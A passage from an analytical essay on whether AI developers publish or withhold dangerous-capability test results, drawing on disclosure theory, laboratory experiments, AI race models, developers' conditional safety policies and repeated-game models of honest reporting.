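| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As testing becomes more common, developers hide fewer scores, but silence becomes a stronger sign that a developer is hiding one. At t = 0.5, most silent developers have no result, whereas at t = 0.99, nine in ten are hiding one. This concealment leads readers to underrate developers that ran no test. At t = 0.9, readers assume a score of 0.24 for them, although their models average 0.5.

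As more developers test, the worst results are the last to be disclosed. Even if 99% of developers test, the lowest 9% of scores stay hidden, and they belong to the models readers most need to know about. To lower the disclosure cutoff to 0.01, about 99.99% of developers would have to test.

The right value of t depends on the test. When a company's own policy requires it to test a flagship model before release, readers can be nearly certain that it ran some kind of test. They can be much less certain that it tested a small update, or that it followed a quick test with weeks of serious elicitation. When a developer publishes some results and omits one, readers may never suspect that it ran another test. A public record of which tests took place would reduce this problem, even without the scores, because readers would know that a result exists.

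### What publication costs

Publishing a good result can also harm the developer. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) showed that such harm lets some companies stay silent even when investors know that they have information. Suppose every developer has run a test and publishing lowers a developer's payoff by 0.1, on the same scale as the scores. If developers hide all scores below c, readers expect a score of c/2 from a silent one. A developer that scores exactly c is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when c − 0.1 = c/2, so c = 0.2. If 10% of developers have run no test, the cutoff rises to 0.35, because silence may then also mean that a developer has no result.

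Disclosing test results can harm a developer by revealing trade secrets. A detailed report may show competitors which tools and training methods get the most out of a model. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* cites interviews in which people working on self-driving cars described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. It also cites a 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially careful about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. These accounts concern research and crash data, so they show only that disclosure can cause such harm in related areas.

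The risk of spreading hazardous details is a better reason for secrecy. A full account of how a model helped plan a biological weapon could help someone build one. This risk is highest for the most dangerous models, since a report on a harmless model contains little that an attacker could use. A responsible developer might therefore publish its reassuring results and withhold its alarming ones, just as a developer that wanted to hide the danger would.

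However, the hazard comes mostly from publishing the method. A developer can say that its model crossed a threshold without explaining how, so the fear of helping attackers is a better reason to withhold the details than to withhold the result. If the developer marks what it has removed, readers know that a result exists and can ask a trusted body to examine it.

### Why a duty to publish can reduce testing

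So far we have assumed that chance determines whether a developer has a result. But developers choose whether to test, and a law that forces them to publish their results can lead them not to test. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) analyzes this problem for a seller whose customers cannot see whether it has tested its product.

Suppose a test costs 0.05 and developers have no duty to publish. If readers believed that a silent developer had run no test, they would credit it with 0.5. The developer could then test in secret, publish any score above 0.5 and hide the rest. Readers would credit it with 0.625 on average, a gain of 0.125, which is more than the test costs. Readers can work this out, so they assume that a silent developer is hiding a bad score, even if it claims to have run no test. The developer has to test and publish to avoid that suspicion.

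Suppose a law requires any developer that runs a test to publish the result, and developers obey it. Readers can then infer that a silent developer ran no test, so they credit it with 0.5. If the developer did test, it would still get 0.5 on average, less 0.05 for the test. It therefore stops testing, and readers no longer see any results, although they saw every result before the law.

Thresholds can make the problem worse. If a regulator allows release whenever it expects a score of at least 0.4, a developer that knows nothing about its model passes because the expected score is 0.5. A test would block the release 40% of the time, so the developer would avoid it even if it were free.

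A law could fix this by requiring developers to test as well as publish, but it would also have to specify the elicitation, or developers could choose a weak test. The argument also depends on developers obeying the duty to publish. If readers think some developers test in secret and illegally hide the results, they will again be suspicious of silence, and honest developers will again have a reason to test.

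### Running many tests and showing the best

A developer that wants a reassuring report can also run too many tests. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) examines a party that privately decides how much research to do and then discloses only the results it chooses. Henry found that the party may do more research than it otherwise would, because its audience expects it to disclose selectively.

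For example, suppose readers believe that a developer ran ten tests, and it shows them seven clean ones, meaning tests in which the model failed to do the dangerous thing. Readers assume that the other three went badly. If they started out thinking that every rate of clean tests from 0 to 1 was equally likely, their best estimate of the rate after x clean results in n tests is (x + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 8/12, or about 0.67.

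The developer now considers running an eleventh test without telling anyone. The test will come out clean with probability 0.67. The developer could then show eight clean results, which readers would take for eight out of ten, raising their estimate to 0.75. If the test went badly, the developer would hide the result and the estimate would stay at 0.67. The extra test raises the estimate by about 0.06 on average, so the developer runs it if that increase is worth more than the test costs. If readers could see every test, a clean eleventh result would raise their estimate to 0.69 and a bad one would lower it to 0.62. The estimate would stay at 0.67 on average, so the developer would gain nothing from the extra test.

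Readers who understand this will assume that the developer ran more than ten tests, and they will keep raising their guess until another test would not be worth running. A developer that stopped at ten would then look as if it had hidden several bad results. So an honest developer must also run the extra tests, only to avoid being taken for a cheat.

In this example readers are not fooled, because they know what a test costs and can work out how many the developer ran. Readers of a system card don't know this. A developer can vary the prompts, the tools and the time limit, and a single run of a short test may cost very little, so ten clean results might be all of a study or a small part of it. If the developer published a list of planned tests before the first run, readers could count the missing ones.

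### Skepticism in the laboratory

All of these models assume that readers treat silence with the right amount of suspicion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which a sender could either disclose private information or withhold it. If the information is a number from 1 to 5 and the sender always wants a high guess, a receiver who followed the theory would guess 1 whenever the sender said nothing.

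The senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback, and the senders took advantage of this.

Many results can stay hidden if readers trust silent developers slightly too much. If readers assumed every silent developer had scored 0.3, all developers with scores below 0.3 would say nothing, even if everyone knew that every developer had run tests. The silent developers' true average would be 0.15. Feedback might teach readers to assume lower scores, but readers of AI safety reports seldom get any, because withheld results rarely come to light.

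A second experiment measured how much it matters whether a sender can lie or only keep quiet. For *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2019), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego recruited 384 undergraduates at New York University for 24 sessions. In each round, an urn held two blue balls and one red one, and only the sender learned the color of the ball drawn. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the color correctly. The sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red, much as a developer gains whenever readers think its model is safe. In half of the treatments the sender could send any message, while in the other half the sender could only name the true color or leave the message blank.

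The researchers also varied how strongly the sender could commit in advance to what it would say. Before seeing the ball, the sender published a plan for what it would say about each color. In most treatments, it could then see the ball and secretly revise the plan. The published plan determined the message with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the treatment. Participants played 25 rounds, each with a new randomly drawn partner, and the analysis uses the last ten.

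The table shows how much information the senders' messages contained. A score of 0 means the messages would not help a perfectly rational receiver guess the color better, and 1 means they would reveal the color every time.

| Chance that the published plan applies | Lying impossible: predicted | Lying impossible: observed | Lying possible: predicted | Lying possible: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
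| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The 20% row is closest to the situation of a developer that decides what to publish after seeing its results. Messages carried no information when senders could lie, but revealed almost everything when senders could withhold the truth but not misstate it. This is good evidence that unraveling can happen, but the conditions were favorable. Every receiver knew that the sender had seen the ball, disclosure was free, and there were only two possible facts. The experiment left out doubt about whether a result exists, which is the main obstacle to unraveling in Dye's model.

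The other rows show that a binding plan helps receivers only if senders can lie. In that case, a sender that binds itself to tell the truth some of the time gives receivers a reason to listen. If a sender cannot lie, a binding plan lets it promise to stay silent about good news as well as bad, so receivers can no longer infer bad news from its silence. Similarly, if a developer announced a policy of never publishing biology scores, nobody could infer anything about a particular model from the missing score.

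With a fully binding plan, the theory predicts that senders will convey the same amount of information whether or not they can lie. In the experiment, participants conveyed more than twice as much when lying was impossible. The gap remained when the researchers used the receivers' actual guesses, with 0.68 when lying was impossible and 0.22 when it was possible. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who did not understand how to exploit their own plans, and they see this as a further reason to make misreporting difficult. They also cite field studies in which unraveling failed for nutrition labels on food and hygiene grades in restaurants, where companies had more reasons to stay silent than the students in the experiment did.

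### The publication record in 2025 and 2026

The July 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found that only three of the seven companies it assessed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. If unraveling worked among AI developers, nearly all of them would publish their results and only the worst would be silent. The count doesn't show whether the other four, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, had run tests and withheld the results, run weak tests or run none.

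A larger count covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. A model card describes a model, usually in less detail than a system card.

| What the documentation contained | Models out of 500 |
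|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 |
| Fields specifically about safety | 376 |
| A keyword about information security | 288 |
| A keyword about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers | 256 |

A card can contain a keyword without reporting a test result. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consisted of general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, with no details of how anyone had tested the model or how it had failed. The number of cards that reported the result of a biological or chemical test is therefore probably well below 256.

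How much a model's card said about safety depended more on the developer than on the model's success. Meta's and Google's cards used more safety-related terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards said about safety and governance. Unraveling requires readers who penalize silence, and the people who download these models do not seem to. They may not care about such risks, or they may expect to run their own tests, which an open-weight model allows. Users of a closed model cannot run their own tests, so a developer that stays silent about one hides more from them.

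Readers can easily infer too much from a gap, as the same count shows. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the researchers left it out of their figures because neither the model cards nor the license terms refer to it. Someone who read only those documents would wrongly conclude that Qwen had no policy. A missing test result may likewise exist elsewhere, such as in a private report to a government.

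Securities filings come closer to the rule that a company may leave things out but may not lie, because false statements in them carry legal risk. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares such filings with 1,901 incidents in which the companies' AI systems had caused harm. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of incidents where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of those that damaged public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

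This study covers incidents, so it does not show that the companies hid test results. They are required to disclose only the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Consistent with that rule, they write about harms that may cost them money and mostly leave out harms to everyone else. Much of the harm from a biological weapon or a large cyberattack would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders, so investors alone may not put enough pressure on developers to publish test results on these risks.

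People inside the companies give mixed accounts of why work stays unpublished. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, a former OpenAI employee wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. A current researcher there said most of its research on the gravest risks was published, while another former employee remembered pressure against publishing work that drew attention to those risks. Two Anthropic researchers said staff were largely free to publish but had to weigh the effort. The post argues that lack of time and modest findings probably explain most unpublished safety research. Test results take less work to publish than research papers, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for withholding them.

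Readers can infer most from silence when they have good reason to think a result exists. If a developer published biology scores for its last five models but not for its sixth, it almost certainly ran the test, and readers should suspect a bad score unless the developer gives another reason for the omission. If a developer has never published such scores, its silence may mean only that it doesn't run the test. The more open developer therefore draws more suspicion for one omission than the other does for publishing nothing, which gives a secretive developer a reason not to start publishing.

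## Whether knowing a rival's results makes development safer

A regulator can respond to an alarming result by demanding more safeguards, but a competitor that reads it may conclude that it has fallen behind and cut its own safeguards. To separate this problem from dishonesty, this section assumes for now that every report is true. Models of technology races can then help answer whether developers would be safer if each knew the other's results.

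### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability x between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is x − s, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

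A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − η, where η is the level of enmity. Every team gets 0 after a disaster. At η = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at η = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. It would then win and get about s − Δ on average. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − η)s. The leader therefore picks the highest safety at which overtaking does not pay, which is

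s = min(1, Δ/η).

With η = 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader's safety is 0.5. The other team gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 by staying behind. To win, it would have to cut its safety below 0.05, so it doesn't try. If the gap is only 0.09, the leader's safety falls to 0.1, and the race ends in disaster 90% of the time.

When each of two teams knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. A team with a capability of 0.95 chooses 0.5 no matter how close its rival is. When teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same safety level. Armstrong and colleagues found that this lack of information is always the safest condition, and they call the general problem "the curse of too much information".

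### What changes when luck matters

In that model the better performer always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They write about two states racing for a military technology, but nothing in the formulas requires the players to be states. If k is a player's performance, x − s, then player i beats player j with probability

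e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)).

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how strongly performance affects who wins. At m = 0 the winner is random. A player with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. In the limit of infinite m, that player always wins, as in the older model. A player's expected payoff is its own safety times its chance of winning, plus (1 − η) times its rival's safety times the rival's chance of winning.

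The players may know neither side's capability, only their own (private information), or both (public information). Public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. A figure in the paper's 2023 manuscript, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, shows private information as the most dangerous condition below m = 6 and public information as the most dangerous above it. Having no information is never riskier than having private information.

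Making capabilities public can make development safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the competitors are. If they discover that they are far apart, the one behind has little hope of winning, and the one ahead can take precautions with little risk of losing. Competitors who discover that they are close each cut safety to gain a small edge. Luck weakens this incentive, because a small edge no longer guarantees victory.

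The payoffs show how much it weakens for two equally capable developers. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is worth ηs more to it than losing, so it gains mεηs/4. But it already wins half the time, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

s = 2/(mη),

up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, both developers choose full safety if m is about 2.2 or lower. At m = 6 they choose 0.37, and in a fully decisive race they choose 0.

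| Both capabilities public, η = 0.9 | Chance of disaster at m = 6 | Chance of disaster in a fully decisive race |
|---|---|---|
| Equal capability | 63% | 100% |
| Capability gap of 1 | 10% | 0% |

Luck makes the close race much safer, but it makes the unequal race somewhat more dangerous because a careless developer that is far behind now wins about one time in seven.

Private information is also dangerous because a weak developer expects to face a stronger rival and cuts its precautions, even when the rival is just as weak. As luck becomes more important, it has less reason to change course, so risk falls more slowly than it does between developers who know they are tied, which is why the ranking switches.

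Public information is not always worse, even in a fully decisive race. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two developers with η = 0.9.

| Maximum capability (μ) | Chance of disaster if neither knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 68% | 67% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

When μ is small, precautions affect the outcome more than ability does, and all developers take large risks whatever they know. When μ is large, the risk is twice as high with public information as with private information. With private information, a reckless winner usually means that both developers were weak, and the chance that both fall in the bottom tenth of the ability range is only 1%. With public information, the winner can be reckless simply because the two developers are close in ability, and the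 chance that they are within a tenth of the range of each other is 19%.

Lower enmity improves safety in every condition. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a pledge by developers to donate part of any enormous profits, which makes losing less bad. Suppose the winner donates half of its profits, and every developer values a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar it keeps. In their formula, this lowers an enmity of 0.9 to about 0.56. With a public gap of 0.45, the leader's safety then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, assuming the winner keeps its promise.

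Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate private information with the missile race of the 1950s. The United States believed it was far behind the Soviet Union, partly because Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". It built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' 4. True reports might have prevented much of that race. For public information, they use the launch of Sputnik, which showed the United States that it was slightly behind and led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite program he had not treated as urgent. These cases make it plausible that knowing a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up, but they were chosen to fit the theory, so they do not test it.

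It is hard to say how decisive AI development is. The manuscript links high m with technologies that improve on existing ones, where everyone knows roughly what more investment will achieve. Developers now make much of their progress by scaling up methods they already understand, which suggests a high m. But several companies have held the lead in turn without driving the others out, which suggests that small leads decide little. Developers' own beliefs matter most, since a company that thinks the next few months will settle everything will act as if m were high. In a forum summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that leading developers published capability results and still invested in safety, contrary to the older model's predictions. They also warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

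### What a dangerous-capability result tells a rival

The race models deal with general capability rather than the dangers covered in safety reports, but the two often go together. A model that can take over a simulated company network after hours of unaided work can probably also do long programming jobs that customers pay for. A rival that reads the result and concludes that it is behind may test less to catch up.

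Competitors learn much more from a test result published before a model's release than from one published after it. Once the model is on sale, they can buy access and measure most of its abilities themselves. They also learn from an early result that a better product is coming, and a competitor might then rush to release its own model first. The risk is therefore greatest for early reports, which are also the most useful to governments and to anyone who needs time to prepare defenses.

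The race models leave out an important benefit of such reports. They assume that each developer knows exactly how much risk its precautions remove, so a rival's result cannot change its estimate. Real developers are often unsure whether their own AI systems are dangerous. Because developers use similar methods, a dangerous ability in one company's system is evidence that another company's system may have it too.

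Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model can help make a biological weapon. Installing safeguards reduces its payoff by 3, and releasing a dangerous model without them reduces it by 10. The expected loss without safeguards is 2, which is less than 3, so the developer does not install them. Then a competitor reports that a similar model can do this, and the developer raises its estimate to 70%. The expected loss is now 7, so it installs the safeguards.

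The same report might also reveal that the developer is behind, so it would lose more by delaying. If news of the gap raised the loss from adding safeguards from 3 to more than 7, the developer would still go without them. Nobody has measured these two effects for real developers. The warning probably matters more when the danger was unexpected or would harm the developer itself, and the race probably matters more when everyone already knew about the danger and learns only who is ahead.

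### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to run such a race. They recruited 471 participants online and analyzed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and earned more that round. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

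A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

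The last two columns below show what each player would earn on average in a nine-round race if both always made the same choice.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Share of Unsafe choices after round one | Earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Earnings if both always choose Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 61 | 59 |
| 60% | 56% | 27 | 59 |
| 90% | 56% | 7 | 59 |

At a maximum of 90%, players who always chose Unsafe together could expect to earn about an eighth of what they would have earned by choosing Safe together. Participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted more Safe choices at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Participants' general taste for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either. A 10% treatment, added later, produced only a modest rise in Unsafe choices.

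In an analysis that was not planned in advance, participants who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors. The association was weaker, and just missed statistical significance, in a second unplanned analysis that accounted for lasting differences between pairs, so part of it may reflect pairs who were careless from the start.

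The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a participant was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. In a simpler analysis that averaged over the players' previous choices, participants who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, possibly because Unsafe choices had put them ahead.

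The experiment can't show whether publicity makes a race safer, because nobody played without seeing the opponent's choices, progress and accumulated risk. Participants also saw how careful their opponent had been, whereas developers in the race models see only a rival's capability. If people copy each other's care as well as carelessness, a report on a developer's precautions might reassure a rival even when its capability scores would alarm it. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player responsible, whereas an AI disaster would also hurt competitors and the public.

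In their basic model, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When they let the loser's carelessness count as well, risk rises in all three information conditions, because each player gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. If both players' safety counts equally, η = 0.9 and neither player knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses 55% as much safety as in the basic model, unless the cap of 1 on safety applies. This version is closer to AI development, where a company in second place can also release a dangerous model.

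### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers have written their concern about rivals into their own rules. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, the company replaced this policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, but it has adopted further commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations too.

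Anthropic's argument resembles the race models. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it added that this had not yet happened. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps the same reasoning.

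People disagree about how much Anthropic's policy changed. A contributor who had pushed for the new version wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. A critic replied in the comments that the old policy had clearly read as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change.

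The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

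Both clauses give competitors a reason to look careful. If Anthropic holds back because it believes a rival is holding back, the rival can get ahead by continuing in secret. If OpenAI keeps strict safeguards because no rival seems to have released a dangerous model without them, a rival that has done so gains by reporting that its model is below the threshold or that its safeguards are strong. The clauses therefore reward some false reports, which makes it hard to assume that all reports are true.

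Suppose a developer gains 2 by holding back if its rival also holds back, and loses 3 if the rival does not. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival is holding back is above 60%. Suppose also that half of all rivals hold back and say so. If 30% of the other half falsely claim to hold back, the chance that such a claim is true is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.15), or 77%, and the developer holds back. If 80% of them lie, the chance is 56%, and the developer goes ahead. In that case, even an honest rival gets no restraint in return for its own, because the developer cannot tell its claim from a false one.

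The developer with the clause has reasons to slant the evidence. If it wants to move faster, it can call a rival's safety report unconvincing, or say that a rival's model is more dangerous than the rival admits. Anthropic itself decides whether it is confident, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has confirmed that a rival's safeguards fall short. OpenAI must announce a change, which at least lets others dispute its reasons. There is no public evidence that either company has deliberately misread a competitor.

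A rival can check some of these claims more easily than others. It can buy access to a released model and see which requests the model refuses, but it cannot see how well the developer protects its models from theft or what it does with unreleased models. A clause that depends on public safeguards is therefore harder to exploit than one that depends on what happens inside the company. Developers could also agree on joint terms, or rely on future dealings to punish a lie, but both work only if someone notices the lie.

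### Reporting only whether a model crossed a threshold

One way to reduce the race hazard is to publish less detail. A developer could announce that its model had crossed a threshold but withhold the score and other details until release. Rivals would still learn of a shared danger, but they could not tell exactly how far ahead or behind they were.

In a fully decisive race, knowing whether a rival's capability is above a threshold improves safety less than one might expect. For example, two developers might have η = 0.9, capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 3 and a threshold at 1. A developer with a capability of 1.5 that knows only its own result chooses a safety of 1.5/1.9, or 0.79, because its rival may well be much weaker. If both developers report "above", it knows that its rival's capability is at least 1. Its choice now depends on its lead over the weakest rival it could face, so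 it chooses 0.5/1.9, or 0.26.

| What each developer knows | Chance of disaster when both are above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Only its own result | 3% |
| Also whether its rival is above the threshold | 30% |
| Also its rival's exact result | 38% |

Coarse reports reduce the chance of disaster here by less than a quarter compared with exact ones, because most of the harm comes from a strong developer learning that its rival is strong too. Both developers are above the threshold in 44% of pairs. Over all pairs, the chance of disaster is 13% when each developer knows only its own result and 27% when results are fully public. With coarse reports it is at least 21%, even if disaster never happens in pairs with only one developer above the threshold.

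When luck plays a larger part, coarse reports reveal too little. Exact results then tend to make the race safer, partly because a developer that is far behind can see that it has little to gain from cutting precautions. If both developers report only "above", neither can see such a gap, so a developer that wants a safer race would have to publish more.

The main argument for coarse reports is that they still help with safety. A report of "above the biology threshold" is enough to alert competitors and regulators, and it reveals little that would help an attacker. A report of "below" is less useful because it is so imprecise. Coarse reports also omit the details that rivals and regulators would need to judge the quality of the tests.

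That loss also makes it harder to check a developer's honesty. If a developer publishes a score, the tools it used and the time it allowed, others can compare these with their own tests once the model is on sale. If it publishes only "below", a later tester who finds the dangerous ability cannot tell whether the developer lied, tested weakly or missed it in good faith. A developer could keep the full record and show it to a government tester in confidence. This would keep the details from its rivals, but they would have to trust the tester.

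## When future dealings make honest reporting pay

In a one-off game, developers A and B each do better by misreporting, whatever the other does. But developers release new models repeatedly, and a developer that lies about its current model will still want others to believe its report on the next one. This gives it a reason to be honest if its lies are sure to come out. We assume for now that lies always come out, either at once or after a delay, and that nobody mistakes an honest error for a lie.

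### The threat that makes honesty pay

The payoffs in each cycle are the same as in the one-off game: 3 each if both developers are honest, 1 each if both misreport, and 5 for a developer that lies while its honest rival gets 0. Suppose each developer follows a grim trigger strategy, reporting honestly until it learns that the other has lied and misreporting in every cycle after that.

If B follows this strategy, A can be honest and get 3 in every cycle, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If A lies and B finds out before the next cycle, A gets 5 now and 1 in every later cycle. Honesty is at least as good if

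3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At δ = 0.9, honesty is worth 30 to A and lying is worth 14, so A reports honestly. At δ = 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and lying is worth about 5.7, so A lies.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) lists five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust, and the others correspond roughly to the four payoffs. Companies cooperate more if mutual cooperation brings larger benefits (the 3), if they would all be hurt when none of them cooperates (the 1), if cheating brings little advantage (the 5), and if a rival's cheating does them little harm (the 0). Reducing the payoff from a lone lie from 5 to 4 lowers the required δ from 0.5 to 0.33. The 0 does not appear in the condition because A expects B to be honest, but it matters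 once A doubts this.

While B punishes A for lying, both lose 2 per cycle, so both would gain by forgetting the lie and starting again. If A expects B to forgive it at once, the threat of punishment does not deter it. A shorter punishment is easier to believe. At δ = 0.9, two cycles of mutual misreporting are enough, because A gains 2 by lying but then loses 2 in each of the next two cycles, and those losses are together worth 3.4 now. B could also punish A without lying to the public, for example by testing A's models itself and publishing the results. This would deter A just as well if A lost as much from it.

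### When a lie takes time to come out

Suppose a lie comes out only after k cycles. Once A has lied, B will punish it whatever it does in the meantime, so A may as well keep lying. It gets 5 in each of k cycles and 1 in every cycle after that, for a total of (5 − 4δ^k)/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good if

δ^k ≥ 0.5.

The table uses δ = 0.9, at which permanent honesty is worth 30.

| Cycles before a lie comes out (k) | Value of lying if the punishment is permanent | Shortest punishment that deters lying |
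|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 2 cycles |
| 3 | 20.8 | 5 cycles |
| 6 | 28.7 | 21 cycles |
| 7 | 30.9 | None is long enough |

The threat of permanent punishment deters lying when the delay before punishment is six cycles, but not when it is seven. If A could lie only once, the threat would deter it even with a delay of 21 cycles. The limit is much lower because a developer that has lied has no reason to stop. A lighter punishment for developers that confess early would give them a reason to stop, but it would also weaken the deterrent against the first lie.

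The temptation to lie depends on how heavily a developer discounts the period before its lie comes out, not on how many release cycles that period contains. If developers started releasing models twice as often, a lie that used to come out after six cycles would come out after twelve. But each cycle would be half as long, so if developers' patience per year stayed the same, the discount factor per cycle, δ, would be closer to 1 and the temptation to lie would not change.

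For AI developers, that period depends partly on who can run the model. AISI published its Zero Energy results about three months after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had claimed that Astra was poor at hacking, those results would have contradicted the claim. But AISI ran its tests with the model's safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't do. Outsiders can't run an unreleased model unless the developer lets them, so a lie about one might come out only through a leak or a lawsuit.

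How long a lie stays hidden also depends on the kind of lie. One employee could expose a false figure at any time, while a weak test is discovered only when someone else tests the model harder. Nobody has measured these delays for AI developers, and any list of exposed lies would understate them because it would omit the lies that are still hidden.

### When the race may end first

Future punishment also deters less if there may be no future dealings. Suppose each cycle has a chance h of deciding the race, after which whether the developers trust each other no longer matters. The next cycle's payoff then arrives only with probability 1 − h, so its weight falls from δ to δ(1 − h). With δ = 0.9 and h = 0.2, the weight is 0.72. Since 0.72² is 0.52 and 0.72³ is 0.37, honest reporting can be sustained only if the delay is at most two cycles.

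| Chance per cycle that the race is decided (h) | Longest delay that honesty survives at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 cycles |
| 5% | 4 cycles |
| 10% | 3 cycles |
| 20% | 2 cycles |
| 30% | 1 cycle |
| 45% | None |

Patience does little to offset this. At h = 0.2, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 still leaves the limit at two cycles.

The race could be decided if one developer gained a lead that no rival could close, perhaps because its models were doing most of its research. A single company's future dealings could also end if it went bankrupt or was taken over. There is no good basis for putting a number on h, but the developers' own estimate of it affects their honesty. A company that believes the next two releases will decide the race has little reason to protect its reputation for later ones. The dispute over how much AI already speeds up research inside Anthropic is therefore relevant to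 trust as well as to safety thresholds.

The calculation probably understates the problem because it leaves out any effect of lying on who wins. A developer that lies can release earlier, which may improve its chance of winning. If winning is worth far more than an ordinary cycle's payoff, even a small improvement in that chance could outweigh the loss of trust.

### Honesty is one equilibrium among many

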